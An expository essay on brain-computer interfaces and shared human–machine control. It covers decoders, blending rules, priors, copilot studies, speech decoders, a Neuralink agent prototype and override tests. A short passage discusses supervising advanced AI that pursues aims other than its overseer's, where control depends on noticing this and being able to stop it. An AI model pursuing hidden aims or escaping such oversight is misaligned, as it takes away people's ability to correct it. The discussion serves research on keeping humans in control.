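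### Steering movements and choosing goals

The number of bits a person has to send also depends on how much of the correcting a machine does. BCI engineers distinguish process control, in which the user continuously steers each part of a task, from goal selection, in which the user picks a result and the system works out how to reach it. Decoding movements preserves the user's authority at every step, but *NI-ACT* (2026) points out that every correction then has to pass through the brain signal. *Evaluating a Semi-Autonomous Brain-Computer Interface Based on Conformal Geometric Algebra* (2019) describes an earlier experiment in which people moved a cursor along a line by one method or the other. Those who selected goals were more accurate and learned faster, though the experiment didn't show whether this would hold for a more complicated real-world task.

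In Ashby's example, a water bath that needs its temperature corrected up or down 100 times a day takes 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. If its owner can build a thermostat by making 1,000 bits' worth of choices, each of those bits replaces about 36 bits of decisions over a year. The thermostat gets the rest of the information by sensing the water directly. The owner gives up nothing that matters by delegating the corrections because, as Ashby showed, someone who sets the target for a perfect regulator has complete control over the outcome, whatever disturbances occur.

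### Driving a car through a brain interface

A car needs continual correction, so driving is a good test of control at the level of movements. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50-year-old man with tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) who drove a Ford Mustang Mach-E in Michigan from California while watching live video from the car. He had two implants with 96 electrodes each, one in the motor cortex and one in the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in planning movements. A decoder translated his attempts to move his right thumb into the movement of markers on his screen, sideways to steer and up or down to change speed. In a simulated town, he could also brake by attempting to click with his left index finger.

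The researchers scored each run as the share of the route he completed, multiplied by 0.8 for every collision and by 0.9 for every lane deviation and every stop sign or red light he ran. On the real courses, they counted a collision whenever a safety driver had to take over because the car was about to hit something.

| Driving task | Runs | Average lag before he saw the car respond | Average score |
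|---|---|---|---|
| Real car on mock city streets | 4 | 1.33 seconds | 0.78 |
| Real car on an obstacle course | 36 | 0.75 seconds | 0.94 |
| Simulated town with traffic | 10 | 0.20 seconds | 0.92 |

Twenty people without paralysis drove the simulated route with a joystick and averaged 0.82. The man had practised longer than they had, and when the researchers compared him with each person separately, he did significantly better than only one of them.

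The participant decided the car's speed and direction from moment to moment. The researchers planned the routes and limited the real car to 4 miles per hour, and the safety driver could stop it at any time. The researchers told him to ignore traffic lights and stop signs on the mock streets. The experiment shows that one person can steer a slow car well using brain signals, but it wasn't designed to test whether he could choose where to go.

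Delay was a more obvious obstacle than a shortage of bits. Zou and colleagues kept the speed low partly because of the lag, which came mainly from the connection between the two states. In 1.33 seconds, a car travels 2.4 metres at 4 miles per hour and 36 metres at 60. A decoder that extracted more bits from the brain would not have made the video arrive any sooner.

### Choosing a plan and judging it

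Choosing a goal takes few bits, because k bits can pick out any one of 2ᵏ plans. At 10 bits per second, a person can choose among 1,024 plans in one second and among a million in two. Ashby imagined searching for one particular atom by asking which half of the visible universe contains it, then which half of that half, and so on. At one question a second, the search would take just over four minutes, provided somebody knew the answer to each question.

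Suppose an AI offers its user two plans, each 5,000 words long. Choosing between them takes one bit. At one bit per character, the plans contain about 50,000 bits, and at the reading rates Zheng and Meister list, the user needs 19 to 30 minutes to read them. If the AI offered 1,024 such plans, reading them all would take 160 to 250 hours, and choosing one would take about a second. Judging whether the plans would work would require more than reading them. Summaries would shorten the reading, but the user would then depend on the AI to include whatever might have changed the decision.

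The stop button in the driving study makes the imbalance easier to see. In a simulation, a car drove itself along a straight road at 5 miles per hour, and the man only had to click when an obstacle, such as a trash can, appeared 20 metres ahead. He needed no special knowledge to see that the car should stop. Using his right index finger, he took 290 milliseconds on average, significantly faster than 18 of the 20 people using a mouse. In a simpler test he averaged 137 milliseconds, though he was less accurate than the comparison group.

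Suppose the button stops an AI that is developing a medicine. The AI has designed a molecule that has passed every test so far but will damage patients' hearts after ten years of use. Pressing the button still takes one bit. If the press had to come in the right second of the year, picking that second from about 32 million would take only 25 bits. Recognising the danger, however, might take a toxicologist years of training and months with the data, so saving a fraction of a second on the press would make no difference.

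The data-rate theorem assumes that the sender already knows the error exactly, so it doesn't cover how the sender learns the error. Conant and Ashby argued in 1970 that a brain can regulate its surroundings successfully only by forming models of them. A person supervising an AI likewise needs some model of what the AI is doing and what will result, which a faster channel out of the brain doesn't provide.

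### When richer goals need a richer channel

Advocates can reply that worthwhile goals are seldom found on a fixed list of options, and that more detailed wishes take more bits to express. The mathematics supports them. In one of Ashby's exercises, a person wants to determine an outcome at 20 bits per second. The channel from that person to the regulator must then carry at least 20 bits per second, however well the regulator handles disturbances.

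The reply holds when people know in detail what they want and the machine has no other way to find out. An artist directing an image-making AI may picture a curve that no sentence describes well, and a dancer controlling a robot may want to change its movement several times a second. The reply is weaker when the person and the machine share a lot of background. For example, the instruction "The same as last week's report, but half as long" settles thousands of details in ten words. The reply also assumes that people form detailed goals much faster than they can express them, which Jiang doubts.

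Musk worried that an AI would not wait for people. If an AI agent pauses for approval and shows its user a 300-word explanation, reading it takes 33 to 54 seconds at Zheng and Meister's rates. Answering yes or no takes well under a second, so making the answer instant would shorten the wait by about 1%. If the user instead dictates a 100-word correction at 160 words per minute, that adds 38 seconds, and sending the correction instantly could cut the total wait roughly in half. That saving is useful, but a company willing to let its AI skip a 90-second pause would have almost as much reason to let it skip a 45-second one.

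### Which losses of control a faster channel would cure

Ashby distinguished two ways a regulator can fail for lack of information. A ship with a stuck rudder has a motor restriction, because the crew can see what to do but cannot do it. A driver behind a rain-covered windscreen has a sensory restriction. Brain interfaces remedy the motor kind, and a faster one could help anyone who needs to make more corrections than their hands and voice can deliver.

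People supervising advanced AI are more like the driver in the rain. They may not understand what the AI is doing, or may learn the consequences too late. Better explanations, independent checks and more time to decide would address these problems directly. An interface that only reads the brain would not address them, and the eyes already deliver more information than people can take in.

A person could still lose some control even if they understood everything. Ashby's result about complete control assumes a regulator that must obey whoever sets the target. An AI with other aims does not fit that assumption, and a faster channel would help only if the person noticed the AI pursuing those aims and could still make it stop.

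Premise 1 requires that people usually know what an AI should do differently and lack only the time to tell it. That could happen in an emergency lasting seconds, or when one person directs a very large number of agents. But lack of time seems unlikely to be the main reason people lose control of systems that can out-think them, because knowing what to tell an AI gets harder as it becomes more capable.

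## How shared control divides authority between person and machine

Someone who leaves the details of a task to a machine stays in charge only if the machine gives way when the two disagree. Premise 3, that the person's intentions settle what the coupled system does, depends on the machine giving way. Engineers have built small coupled systems for decades, mostly robotic arms, wheelchairs and cursors, and each one needs a rule for handling disagreement. In most of them the person can overrule the machine, though sometimes only by persisting, and only if the designers allowed for what the person wants. The rule is usually easy to inspect, but much of the machine's authority comes from less visible sources, such as the probabilities it assigns to the person's possible goals.

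### From a command to a movement

In shared control, a person's commands and a machine's own commands jointly steer a device. *Shared Control/Autonomy*, by Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, dates the term to the early 1970s. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used it for systems that observed an operator's input, inferred the task and adjusted the robot's actions to suit it.

The steps are much the same today. Suppose someone with paralysis wants a robotic arm to fetch a cup. The system reads the person's input from a joystick, their eyes or a brain decoder. It infers the goal, often by comparing the input with a list of candidates, such as the objects a camera has found on the table. It then computes assistance, the movement that would best reach that goal. An arbitration rule combines the person's command with the machine's or chooses between them. The arm moves, the person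 sees the result and reacts, and the cycle repeats many times a second.

Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, describe several ways to arbitrate between the person and the machine. Designers can assign each part of a task to one or the other in advance. They can switch control back and forth at set moments, which is called mode switching. They can have both act at the same time on different parts of the task; for example, the person positions the robot's hand while the machine sets its grip. Or they can continuously blend the person's commands with the machine's.

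Hagenow and colleagues reviewed 195 papers from 2020 to 2024. In 32 of them, the system blended the person's input with the machine's, and in 12 the person and machine took turns. Evidence about how people fare with these systems is limited. Forty-one of the papers had fewer than two participants, and studies with more than two had a median of 10.

### Blending two commands

The usual formula for blending is a weighted average:

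u = (1 − a) u_person + a u_machine

Here u_person and u_machine are the commands from the person and the machine, such as the velocity each would give the arm, and u is the velocity the arm actually gets. The weight a runs from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does.

Most of the argument is about how to set a. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* proposed tying it to the machine's confidence in its prediction of the person's goal, so that the machine helps more when it is surer. In *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) then studied what users consider good arbitration. They concluded that a should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user, and even on who the user is.

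Under this formula, if the person and the machine command full speed in opposite directions, the arm moves the person's way when a is below one half and the machine's way when it is above. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) limited a to 0.8 so that the user would always have some control. At that limit, the arm in such a conflict still moves the machine's way at 60% of full speed. The user can prevail only if continued pushing lowers the machine's confidence. If the user stops pushing, only the machine's command remains.

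### The cup and the pill bottle

Suppose a gripper hovers midway between a cup on its right and a pill bottle on its left. Based on past use, the machine estimates a 90% chance that the user wants the cup and a 10% chance that the user wants the bottle. Statisticians call these starting probabilities the prior.

Today the user wants the pill bottle and pushes left. The signal is noisy, but a push to the left is three times as likely if the user wants the bottle as if the user wants the cup. By Bayes' rule, each one triples the odds on the bottle, which start at 1 to 9 and become 3 to 9, 9 to 9 and 27 to 9. The machine heads for the more likely goal and sets its weight a equal to the probability it has calculated for that goal. The user and the machine both command full speed.

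| Pushes toward the bottle | Probability of the bottle | Machine's weight | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0.75, toward the cup | Moves toward the cup at half speed |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50, toward either | Stops if the machine still favours the cup |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75, toward the bottle | Moves toward the bottle at full speed |

After the first push, the user contributes a quarter of full speed to the left and the machine three quarters to the right, so the arm moves right. The user cannot tell whether the decoder misread the push or the machine read it correctly and outweighed it.

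If only the prior changes, so that the cup and the bottle start out equally likely, one push raises the bottle's probability to 75% and the arm goes left at full speed. The different result comes entirely from the prior, which was in place before the user did anything and which someone who inspected only the blending rule would not find.

The strength of a prior can be measured in bits, like the information rates in earlier sections. Odds of 9 to 1 are about 3.2 bits of evidence for the cup, and each push supplies about 1.6 bits against it, so two pushes cancel the prior exactly. If the cup started at 99%, the user would need five pushes to make the bottle the more likely goal, and if it started at 99.9%, the user would need seven.

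Using the prior is still reasonable. If the machine's figures are right, then three times out of four when it sees a single push to the left, the user wants the cup and the push was noise. Discounting that push gives better results on average, especially for people whose signals are hardest to read. But unusual intentions take more effort to express, and some of them matter a great deal, as when someone who normally wants a drink needs a painkiller.

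A goal missing from the machine's list fares even worse, because its prior is zero and no amount of evidence can raise it. Belsare and colleagues tested this with 18 participants, who used a joystick to guide a robot arm to an object placed behind and between two others. When the machine's list held only the two objects in front, people took longer and pushed harder than they did with no assistance. The arm kept steering toward one of the wrong objects, and one participant concluded that the task was impossible. People were faster and pushed less when the machine found the objects itself, using a camera on the arm, than when it used the incomplete list.

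The machine's own movements can also count as evidence of what the user wants. In that system, confidence in a goal depended partly on whether the user was pushing toward it (a weight of 0.3) and partly on how close the arm was to it (0.7). This rule makes sense when the user has steered the arm there. But if the machine has pulled the arm toward the cup against the user's push, the shorter distance raises its confidence that the user wants the cup, and the user also has to overcome that added confidence.

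### Trautman's objection to averaging

In 2015 the roboticist Pete Trautman argued that linear blending is unsound in general, however well engineers choose the weight. Suppose a wheelchair user wants to pass a post on the left, and the machine has planned a path on the right. An even blend of the two commands takes the chair straight into the post, although both plans were safe. The stalled arm in the second row of the table is a milder case of the same problem.

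Trautman started from a model of the joint probability of the operator's actions, the robot's actions and the movements of people nearby. He showed that linear blending follows from this model only under restrictive assumptions, including that the operator and the machine each favour a single course of action. He also objected that a machine uses the operator's input inconsistently when it predicts the goal from that input and then blends the prediction with the same input.

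His alternative is to search for a joint plan that scores well on safety, efficiency and agreement with the operator. At the post, such a system would steer either left or right, never between the two. That avoids the crash but doesn't settle whether the operator or the machine chooses the direction. If the model gives little weight to agreement with the operator, the operator could push left and be carried smoothly to the right.

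### Helping before the goal is certain

Blending usually begins by predicting one goal, but the machine may not be able to do this confidently until the user has nearly reached it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) instead has the machine keep a probability for every goal and choose the action with the least expected work remaining. If the cup and the bottle both stand at the far end of the table, moving the arm forward helps in either case, so the machine can start before it is clear which one the user wants.

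Finding the best action exactly would take too much computing, so the researchers used an approximation called hindsight optimization. It scores each action as if the person's goal were about to become known, then averages the scores over the possible goals. Because the method assumes the goal will soon be revealed anyway, it gives no benefit to pausing to ask the person.

In a user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input using hindsight optimization than using a standard method that predicts the person's goal and then blends their input with the robot's, although some disliked the loss of control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to people and robots working side by side.

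This method treats the user's input largely as evidence about the goal, so the user overrules the machine by changing the probabilities it assigns to each goal. The prior therefore matters as much as before. In the earlier example, the gripper is midway between the cup and the bottle after one push to the left. If the method minimizes only the expected distance to the goal, each centimetre toward the cup brings the gripper a centimetre closer to the goal with probability 75% and takes it a centimetre farther away with probability 25%, so the arm still moves toward the cup.

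*Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes a system trained to give the person more authority at decision points, where the robot has several options, such as two candidate goals or two ways round an obstacle. The machine has more control between those points. This fits premise 3 well because the person has more say when a different intention would lead to a different outcome. However, the system can do this only when it detects that there is a choice.

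### Assistance learned from data

Other systems learn how to help without a list of goals. In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine trained a neural network to estimate the value of each available action from observations that include the user's input. The system then considers only the actions whose estimated value is close enough to the best, and takes the one most similar to the user's own. They tried it with people landing a simulated spacecraft and a real quadcopter.

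A tolerance setting determines who can overrule whom. A loose setting lets through nearly everything the user does, while a tight one has the machine take its own best action almost regardless of the user's input. In between, the user's action goes through as long as the network rates it as acceptable. For example, a network trained to land might give hovering a low rating, even if the pilot wanted to hover and look around.

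In 2023, Takuma Yoneda and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into realistic examples of its training data, in this case skilled actions. To assist a user, the system adds some noise to the user's command, and the model removes it. The result resembles both the original command and the training examples.

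The amount of noise has the same role as a in the blending formula. With no noise, the user's command passes through unchanged. The maximum amount erases the command, and the model produces a skilled action unrelated to it. An observer could not tell from smooth, competent movement alone how much noise the designers had chosen.

In 2024 a group that included Jonathan Kao of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tried to leave more control to the user. Its assistant intervenes only when it calculates that its own action would be better than the user's, averaged over all the goals the user might have. But the machine still makes that comparison, and the result depends on which goals count as possible.

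### Taking turns, and letting users set the terms

Mode switching avoids mixing the person's commands with the machine's. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* describes systems in which the robot carries out a complete, preset action when a brain interface detects a particular mental state, such as an imagined movement. These systems work well because the robot performs the action better than a person could through direct brain control, but users wanted more say in what it did.

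In such a system, the person is in charge until the switch, when the machine takes over. The most important design choices are then how often the detector triggers by mistake and whether the person can interrupt the machine. Neuralink's jumping cursor works like a very brief mode switch, and the user can undo a wrong jump only after it happens.

Users can also set the arbitration rule themselves. Northwestern University's *Shared Control* describes an exploratory study in which people with and without spinal cord injuries used speech to adjust the function that governed how much control the machine had. Someone using the arm with the cup and the bottle could ask that *a* never exceed 0.4. The first push would then move the arm toward the bottle, but only at a fifth of full speed. The limit would also weaken the machine's help on the many occasions when it has guessed correctly.

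A person who sets the rule in advance, as with a thermostat, can keep real authority even when the machine makes each movement. But they would also need to control the prior and the list of goals, and a slider for *a* changes neither.

### The UCLA copilots

Kao's laboratory at UCLA has combined these methods with brain signals. The team's 2025 paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, grew out of a 2024 preprint by Lee, Lee and colleagues, *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*. They use "copilot" to mean AI software that infers what the user is trying to do and helps complete it.

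Three people without impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down took part. The team also tested two other people with paraplegia for a day each, but did not continue with them because the decoder could not read their attempted leg movements well. The results therefore describe only people whose signals were already usable.

Participants wore a cap that recorded the brain's electrical activity at the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). The paralysed man tried to move his left leg, right leg or both legs, or kept still, to send a cursor left, right, up or down. The others actually moved their hands and feet. A neural network extracted features from the signal. A Kalman filter, which keeps revising an estimate as noisy measurements arrive, turned those features into a velocity and adapted as the signal drifted.

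People look where they want the cursor to go, and eye movements show up in EEG, so a decoder could learn to follow the eyes by accident. To prevent this, the researchers showed each movement instruction at a random place on the screen during training. Afterwards, they could not recover the instruction's location from the network's features better than chance.

In the cursor task, eight targets surrounded a central one. Each was 2.3 centimetres wide, and the participant had 24 seconds to reach the correct one and stay on it for half a second. The copilot had the positions of all nine targets but not the identity of the one the researchers had asked for. Its only other information was the cursor's position and the decoded velocity. It used these to assign each target a strength of attraction, and the combined attractions pulled on the cursor. The researchers had trained it on simulated users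 with delayed and erratic signals.

The system computed the cursor's velocity as 0.6 times the decoder's output plus 0.3 times the copilot's. Because the copilot's pull grew stronger as the cursor approached a target, the machine's share of control there could be much larger than the two-to-one weighting in the person's favor suggests.

The results fit that pattern. The copilot cut the median time people spent trying to settle on the target after first touching it from 4.74 seconds to 0.05, but it did not significantly shorten the time they took to first touch it. In the published paper, the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many targets per minute with the copilot as without it. The preprint had reported a 4.3-fold gain for him and a 2.3-fold gain for the other participants.

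A second copilot helped participants move coloured blocks with a robotic arm. Participants steered the arm over a table, and a camera system located the blocks and the crosses marking where they belonged. The copilot picked up a block when the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of it, and put it down when the arm came that close to a cross. Without the copilot, a participant had to hold the arm roughly still for four seconds to grasp or release a block.

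The first arm task was to move one specified block to one specified cross. The paralysed man succeeded in none of 32 attempts without the copilot and in 10 of 32 with it. The other three participants together succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts without the copilot and in 63 of 80 with it.

In a harder task, participants moved four randomly scattered blocks to four crosses in a set order, and could correct their mistakes. With the copilot, the man finished with 93% of the blocks in the right place and took a median of about six and a half minutes. According to UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), he could not complete the task without AI. The paper's supplement lists no unaided trials of the four-block task, so the best evidence for that claim is his score of 0 out of 32 on the easier task.

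The user had full control of steering the arm. The copilot could override the user only on when to grasp and when to let go. The arm would pick up an unwanted block if the user steered too close to it, and would put a block down on an empty cross if the user carried it too close, even if it was the wrong cross.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández said that the AI helps "without taking control away from the user". He also called the work a preliminary proof of concept, with one patient and tasks that weren't designed to resemble daily life.

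### What the copilots could do without the brain signal

One way to test Fernández's claim is to estimate how well each copilot would have done if the brain signal had carried no information. If a copilot would have done just as well, the person decided nothing.

In the experiment with the arm, the researchers chose the block and the cross at random from 16 possible pairings. Without access to the instruction, a system would average at most 2 correct pairings out of 32. The paralysed man got 10, so his signals must have influenced which block went where, even though he could not have finished the job alone.

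The cursor task is harder to judge. A copilot that picked one target at random and stuck to it would be right one time in eight, far below the participants' median success rate of 100%. However, the rules did not penalise resting on a wrong target, so a machine could ignore the person, visit all eight targets in turn and wait half a second at each. At the decoder's top speed of 5.84 centimetres per second, visiting all eight would take about 13 seconds, within the 24 allowed, and the machine would reach the correct target after 7.4 seconds on average. In earlier sessions, with larger targets and no copilot, participants' median times ranged from 7.0 to 10.1 seconds.

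Nothing suggests that the copilot behaved like this. The researchers trained it to respond to a user's signal, and participants' average paths with it ran fairly straight to the target. But the calculation shows that a high success rate on this task is weak evidence that the person chose the target. Running the copilot on random or recorded signals would show how much of the success came from the user's brain signals, but neither the preprint nor the supplement reports such a test.

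### Two experiments from 2026

More capable AI can now supply far more of the final result. In *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces* (2026), Wang, Huang and colleagues had people picture a simple shape while looking at a screen of flickering patches. Each patch flickered at its own frequency, which shows up in the EEG when someone attends to that patch. The software kept moving the patches to where they would be most informative, and reconstructed the shape in about two minutes or less from a single EEG channel. The person decides the outline, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator, can then turn it into a detailed picture by filling in whatever the person didn't specify.

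In *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026), the machine did nearly all of the physical work. The 18 participants, none of them disabled, wore a headset and an EEG cap. They chose an object by looking at it for three seconds, then chose between "Place" and "Use" by imagining pushing with the left arm or pulling with the right. A general-purpose robot model then carried out the action, such as opening a drawer or bringing a mug to the user's face. It had learned these actions from about 90 minutes of demonstrations.

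The robot succeeded in 144 of 146 actions, and every task took less than three minutes. The actions were much more varied than moving blocks, and for each one the user had to send only a choice of object and one bit.

The brain signal contributed less than the success rate suggests. In offline tests, the decoder identified the imagined movement correctly 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. During the tasks, accuracy rose to 86%, partly because the system waited for three matching predictions in a row and partly because users could correct it. The headset displayed the chosen command for five seconds before sending it, and users could reverse it by looking away. Because there were only two commands, reversing a wrong one always produced the right one.

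Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that eye tracking alone could have handled every input. An attentive user could have completed the tasks even with a decoder that guessed at random, though they would have had to reverse about half the commands. The participants decided what the robot would do, in the sense that premise 3 requires, but they could have done so without a brain interface.

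## Tests of who decides in a coupled system

A coupled system can perform well without its user deciding anything, so a high success rate does not establish premise 3, that the person's intentions settle what the system does. Four tests give better evidence. A system passes the substitution test if a different intention would have changed the outcome, and the override test if the person can stop or reverse the machine in time. It passes the origin test if the goal did not come from the machine. It passes the answerability test if its action responds to the person's reasons and can be traced to someone who understood the system. Existing systems do best on the substitution test, at least for the choices their designers planned for. Overrides can fail under pressure, and writing assistants can change people's opinions without their noticing.

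### How the tests differ

Suppose a user has a robotic arm fetch a cup. In the substitution test, researchers change only the user's intention, keep the table, arm and software the same, and see whether the arm goes somewhere else. They can ask the user to want the pill bottle instead, or feed the machine brain activity recorded when somebody wanted the bottle. This test matches the definition of deciding in premise 3. But passing the test covers only the alternatives the researchers tried, and the arm may still be unable to fetch anything missing from its list of goals.

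The user may also want the cup and then notice a wasp in it. The arm passes the override test only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is done.

An arm that reads the goal once and then finishes the job without further input can pass the substitution test and fail this one.

Suppose the arm's screen has shown advertisements for cold drinks all morning. The user wants a drink, gets it and could have stopped the arm at any point, but the machine helped create the desire. Researchers can measure this influence with the reverse of the substitution test, in which they randomly assign similar people to machines that make different suggestions. If people's goals follow the suggestions, the machines helped set those goals.

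The test of answerability comes from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who in 2018 proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control" over autonomous systems such as weapons and self-driving cars. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to people's relevant reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The tracing condition requires its actions to be traceable to at least one designer or user who understood what it could do and their own responsibility for it. Suppose a thirsty user tells a robotic arm to fetch a cup that contains cleaning fluid. If the arm fetches it, it follows the command but fails the tracking condition, because it doesn't respond to the user's reason for asking. If nobody involved knew that the arm couldn't tell water from cleaning fluid, it also fails the tracing condition.

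These tests can conflict. An arm that does not bring the cleaning fluid tracks the user's reason better than one that carries out every command, but it must be able to ignore a command. A user who does want the cleaning fluid, to wipe the table, then needs an override.

### A substitution test with recorded brain signals

The clearest example of a substitution test is *NI-ACT*, a November 2026 paper in which researchers in Beijing used recordings of monkeys' brain activity to determine which cube a simulated robot arm would grasp.

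The researchers first had to make sure that the robot couldn't identify the target from the picture alone. A robot that learns from demonstrations can seem to respond to a brain signal when it is actually relying on the picture. If every demonstration ends with the red cube in the gripper, the robot will lift the red cube whatever the signal. They therefore placed three coloured cubes in three of seven possible directions and had a scripted controller demonstrate each layout three times, once with each cube as the target. Each picture then had three correct answers, so a choice based only on the picture would be right one time in three. They also switched off a part of the robot's network that could have settled the ambiguity by picking a target at random.

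For each run, an encoder turned one second of the monkey's brain activity into a list of 128 numbers. The robot received this list at the start, along with camera images and the positions of its own joints. It had no coordinates or labels for the cubes.

When the recording matched the target, the robot lifted the correct cube in 27 of 30 new scenes and never lifted a wrong one. The researchers then swapped in a recording from a trial in which the monkey was aiming in a different direction, and changed nothing else. With that recording, the robot lifted the original target in none of the 30 scenes.

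That zero is limited evidence, because a robot that simply broke down when it received an odd signal would also have scored zero. In 14 of the scenes, the substituted direction pointed at empty table, so there was nothing to lift. The other 16 scenes, where the substituted direction held another cube, provide better evidence. The robot followed the new direction in 13 of them and lifted nothing in the other three. If it had ignored the signal and chosen among the three cubes at random, it would have matched the new direction 13 or more times only about once in 8,600 attempts. Changing the signal sent the robot to a different cube, so the signal did more than enable the robot to work.

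The score of 27 out of 30 depended partly on a favourable selection of recordings. When the researchers paired the same scenes with other recordings of the correct direction, the robot succeeded in 21 scenes in one run and 23 in another. The effect of substituting the signal was more consistent. In a larger comparison with 132 scenes and four versions of the signal, the robot lifted the original target after a swap in 1, 1, 3 and 11 scenes. The 11 came from the least accurate encoder, which misclassified the direction nearly a quarter of the time and so probably classified some of the substituted signals as the original direction.

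That comparison also shows that "the intention" in the brain can mean either the final target or the movement under way. The monkey was reaching through a maze whose barriers often forced it to start by moving its hand away from the target. Signals from the premotor cortex, which helps plan movements, led to 102 correct grasps out of 132, while signals from the primary motor cortex over the same period led to 70. Premotor activity still reflected the target during a detour, whereas motor cortex activity reflected the current movement. This result comes from one session with one animal, but it suggests that where surgeons place an implant affects which of a person's intentions a machine acts on.

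No user took part in these tests. The monkeys had made their reaches in earlier experiments and never saw the robot or the cubes, so the results show that a brain signal can carry a choice to a robot, but not that anyone made a choice about the cubes. The design also has no override. The robot kept the same goal for the whole run, which could last about 23 seconds, and the researchers list letting the intention change partway through as future work. The lack of an override would matter more if the system read the intention earlier. In another animal, the researchers used only brain activity from the half-second before the cue to move, and the robot still approached the right cube in 29 of 30 scenes. Acting this early saves time, but the robot may carry out a plan that the person was about to drop.

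Other laboratories could copy the method with little extra work, since they already have recordings to substitute. It would supply the comparison missing from the UCLA copilot study.

### When a language model finishes the sentence

Speech decoders raise a harder problem, because their users can intend a huge number of different sentences. Typically, one network estimates from brain activity which speech sounds the user is attempting, and a language model estimates which words are likely to follow one another. The software looks for the sentence with the highest combined score:

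score = log P(signals | sentence) + w log P(sentence).

The first term measures how well the sentence fits the brain activity, and the second measures how likely it is in ordinary English. The designers choose the weight w. If w is 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, and the language model has the same role as the machine's prior over goals when a robotic arm chooses between a cup and a pill bottle.

Suppose a nurse offers a patient a new medicine, and the patient tries to say "I can't take it." The brain signals favour "can't" over "can" by 8 to 1, but the language model assigns "I can take it" 20 times the probability of "I can't take it" in this context. With w at 1, the software prints "I can take it" because the combined odds favour it by 2.5 to 1. It would print the same sentence if the patient had meant "I can take it", so the patient's intention doesn't determine which of these two sentences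 is printed.

Such cases should be rare in a good decoder. A decoder passes a demanding substitution test when people attempt many different sentences and it gets nearly all the words right, because no language model could guess those sentences unaided. Губайловский reports in *Компания Илона Маска Neuralink показала управление ИИ-агентом Grok с помощью мысли* that Casey Harrell, a man with ALS, has used a BrainGate decoder for more than 3,800 hours. He speaks at 56 words a minute, with accuracy above 99% in tests and 92% in everyday life.

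An average can still hide the errors that matter most. A language model's mistakes tend to be fluent and fit the context, so a listener has little reason to question them. *A Lost Voice Regained* describes a decoder that speaks in a synthetic version of its user's former voice, which makes a wrong sentence sound even more like the person. Researchers could test for such errors with pairs of sentences that sound alike but mean opposite things, in a context that favours one of them. They could also run the decoder on activity recorded when the user was not trying to speak, to see how much the language model writes by itself.

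Whether the user can correct a mistake in time depends on whether the words go into a text message or a phone call. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, reports that a participant in VOICE, Neuralink's speech trial, reached 75 words a minute in the first week with an error rate of 5.8%. If that rate counts words, about four a minute are wrong. In a text message, the participant can fix them before sending, and Neuralink has improved the editing tool for this. In a phone call, the software sends the synthetic voice directly to the listener, who hears the mistake before the participant can correct it.

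Neuralink also took some control away from the user. Participants used to start and stop the decoder themselves, but the software now detects when they are trying to speak. This spares people with severe paralysis a tiresome task. But starting the decoder also confirmed that they meant to say something, which the software now infers.

### Directing a Grok agent

On 29 October 2026 Neuralink published a video of a VOICE participant giving orders to an AI agent through his implant. He silently said "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent based on Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, carried it out on his computer. According to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), the agent took over the screen and opened YouTube for the participant, Kenneth, who was diagnosed with ALS seven years ago. Engineers built the prototype during a three-day hackathon and tested it successfully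 with one patient, Гоменюк reports in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok* (2026). They did most of the work at the participant's home, where he and his family could comment on each version.

Of the demonstrations so far, this prototype comes closest to what advocates of merging have in mind, though Grok remained a separate system. The prototype applies goal selection to a whole computer. 凤凰网 points out that one sentence can replace dozens or hundreds of cursor actions without extra electrodes.

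The saving comes from leaving more to the agent. "Open YouTube" leaves little to decide, and the user can see at once whether it worked. "Sort out my prescription" is about 24 bits at one bit per character, but the agent may then have to choose a pharmacy, a delivery date, a payment card and perhaps a cheaper brand. The user decided that the agent should order the medicine, and a different command would probably have produced a different result. But if the agent picks its usual pharmacy and the user would have preferred another, the choice of pharmacy fails the substitution test. Whether this is a problem depends on how much the user cares about the choice and whether the agent asks.

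Stopping an agent is harder for someone who can neither move nor speak. A silent "stop" has to pass through the same decoder as the original command. If the decoder has drifted enough to misread the command, it may misread "stop" too. An eye tracker, or a carer at the keyboard, would let the user stop the agent without relying on the decoder.

### The override on the Boeing 737 MAX

The crash of Lion Air Flight 610 on 29 October 2018 shows that an override can exist and still fail. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had automatic trim software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, and on this flight a false reading triggered it repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could start again five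 seconds after each correction. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

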